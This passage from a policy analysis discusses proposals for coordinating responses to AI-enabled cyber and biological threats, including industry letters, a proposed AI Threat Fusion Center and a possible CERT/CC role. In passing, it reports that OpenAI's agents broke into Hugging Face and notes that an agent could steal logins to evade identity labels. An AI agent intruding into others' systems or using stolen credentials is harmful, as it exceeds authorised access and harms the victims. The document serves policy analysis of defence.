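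The associations also wanted CISA to concentrate on its core work, which they said included sharing information with companies. The agency may struggle to share more. Security Boulevard's *Trade Groups Urge Faster Federal Action to Address AI-Driven Cyber Risks* reports broad job cuts at the agency and a proposed $707 million budget cut, which Congress had so far held off.

The associations were less keen on requirements. They described testing and cooperation with AI developers as voluntary, and asked the government to simplify the rules on reporting cyber incidents, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's disclosure rule for listed companies. Overlapping forms waste the time of staff who are handling an attack, but fewer reporting duties would leave the government with less information for coordinating a response, unless it replaced them with one good form.

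According to OODA Loop, 116 companies and other organisations signed the open letter of 27 August. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, along with telecom and financial companies. In OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the signatories ask governments to strengthen existing channels for sharing threat intelligence and to coordinate response and recovery around the world. They also want public money for hospitals, water utilities and local governments that can't afford good security. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* notes that they proposed no specific sums from governments or themselves.

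The letter appeared the day after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, but it discusses attackers in general and doesn't mention AI developers' own agents. The signatories don't ask for a duty to warn victims. Their most useful request to AI companies is to make agents' identities "traceable and accountable". If OpenAI's agents had carried a reliable label, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day, although an agent that steals someone else's login can get around a label.

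Both letters are fair evidence that businesses see coordination as partly the government's job. A hospital has no commercial relationship with most AI developers, and no industry group represents everyone a hacker might attack. Some signatories would also benefit financially, because the public money they request would buy security products they sell.

### Hersman's AI threat fusion centre

Several proposals would combine industry and government channels. The most developed is in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 15 July 2026). Hersman studies national security risks at GovAI, a research organisation, and used to run the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. She was responding to the June shutdown, which Anthropic disputed, arguing that it rested on a narrow jailbreak. In her view, officials and the company had to invent rules on the spot because they had no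 established way to examine the same facts.

She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where companies and intelligence agencies could exchange secret information. It would begin with biological risks, because the channels for cyberattacks are already better developed. She leaves open which agency would host it. Her model is the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from different agencies, but companies would help govern the new centre. She also wants it kept separate from domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection.

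The government and the companies would share costs and staff, though Hersman gives no budget. Companies already spend money on safety and could lend specialists temporarily, like military reservists. In return, they might get relief from some liability and a safe harbour under export control law. Most proposals overlook the obstacle that export rules create. A developer can face civil or criminal penalties for sending someone details useful for making a weapon, even as a warning, so keeping quiet may be legally safer.

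In a hypothetical case, a developer notices that a group of accounts is asking a series of connected questions about a dangerous virus. It would send the centre the pattern, the worrying prompts and the model's answers, but not identifiable user records or its own trade secrets. Staff with security clearances would compare the pattern with classified intelligence, perhaps about a foreign weapons programme, and with anonymised data from other developers. The companies would not exchange data directly, which would reduce the antitrust risk. If the centre found a match, it could alert the national security agencies. It could also send the developers a version of the finding that left out the secret sources, so that they could search for the same pattern and adjust their filters.

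Keeping the centre away from the police should encourage companies to report, but if the accounts belong to someone about to release a pathogen, somebody has to identify and stop that person. The centre would need a narrow emergency route to the police, with written conditions that companies know about beforehand. The choice of host could also affect companies' willingness to report. The office of the Director of National Intelligence is an obvious candidate, but the director runs the Super Intelligence Force alongside Ferguson, the head of the FTC. That arrangement would make it harder for companies to trust the firewalls Hersman wants against using shared data for punishment.

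The centre would have done little for Hugging Face or Services Australia. Hersman designed it to deal with people who misuse models, and published her plan six days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Requiring clearances would also limit participation to a small, mostly American group. That is sensible for intelligence on weapons, but an Australian agency with an intruder on its website needs to be able to call someone who can respond without a clearance.

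### A neutral host for everything else

Other mixed designs avoid most of the secrecy. In a letter of 13 May, the Office of Rep. Latta (2026) asked the White House's cyber director to bring officials and companies together to handle the many software flaws that AI was finding. Trump's order of 2 June put the Treasury, which is new to AI but knows the banks well, in charge of a clearinghouse for this work. According to Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the clearinghouse will scan software with AI companies and infrastructure operators, check the findings and decide which patches to release first. The clearinghouse deals only with software flaws, as does the coordination group that the White House launched in July.

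For incidents, a better host might be one of the research centres that the US government funds but doesn't run directly. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to let such centres help test advanced models, because their contracts restrict outside work and they don't depend on developers' money. One of them, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, runs CERT/CC, which already passes warnings between companies that don't trust each other. CERT/CC could take a warning from anyone, find a contact at the victim, and publish the lessons without names, much as NASA does with pilots' safety reports. It could not force developers to report incidents, so Congress would still have to require that.

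Federal funding would leave such a centre exposed to politics. In April 2025, officials extended the government contract for running the main public catalogue of software flaws just before it was due to expire. Fees from developers would be steadier, but they would give those companies some influence over the people who receive complaints about them.
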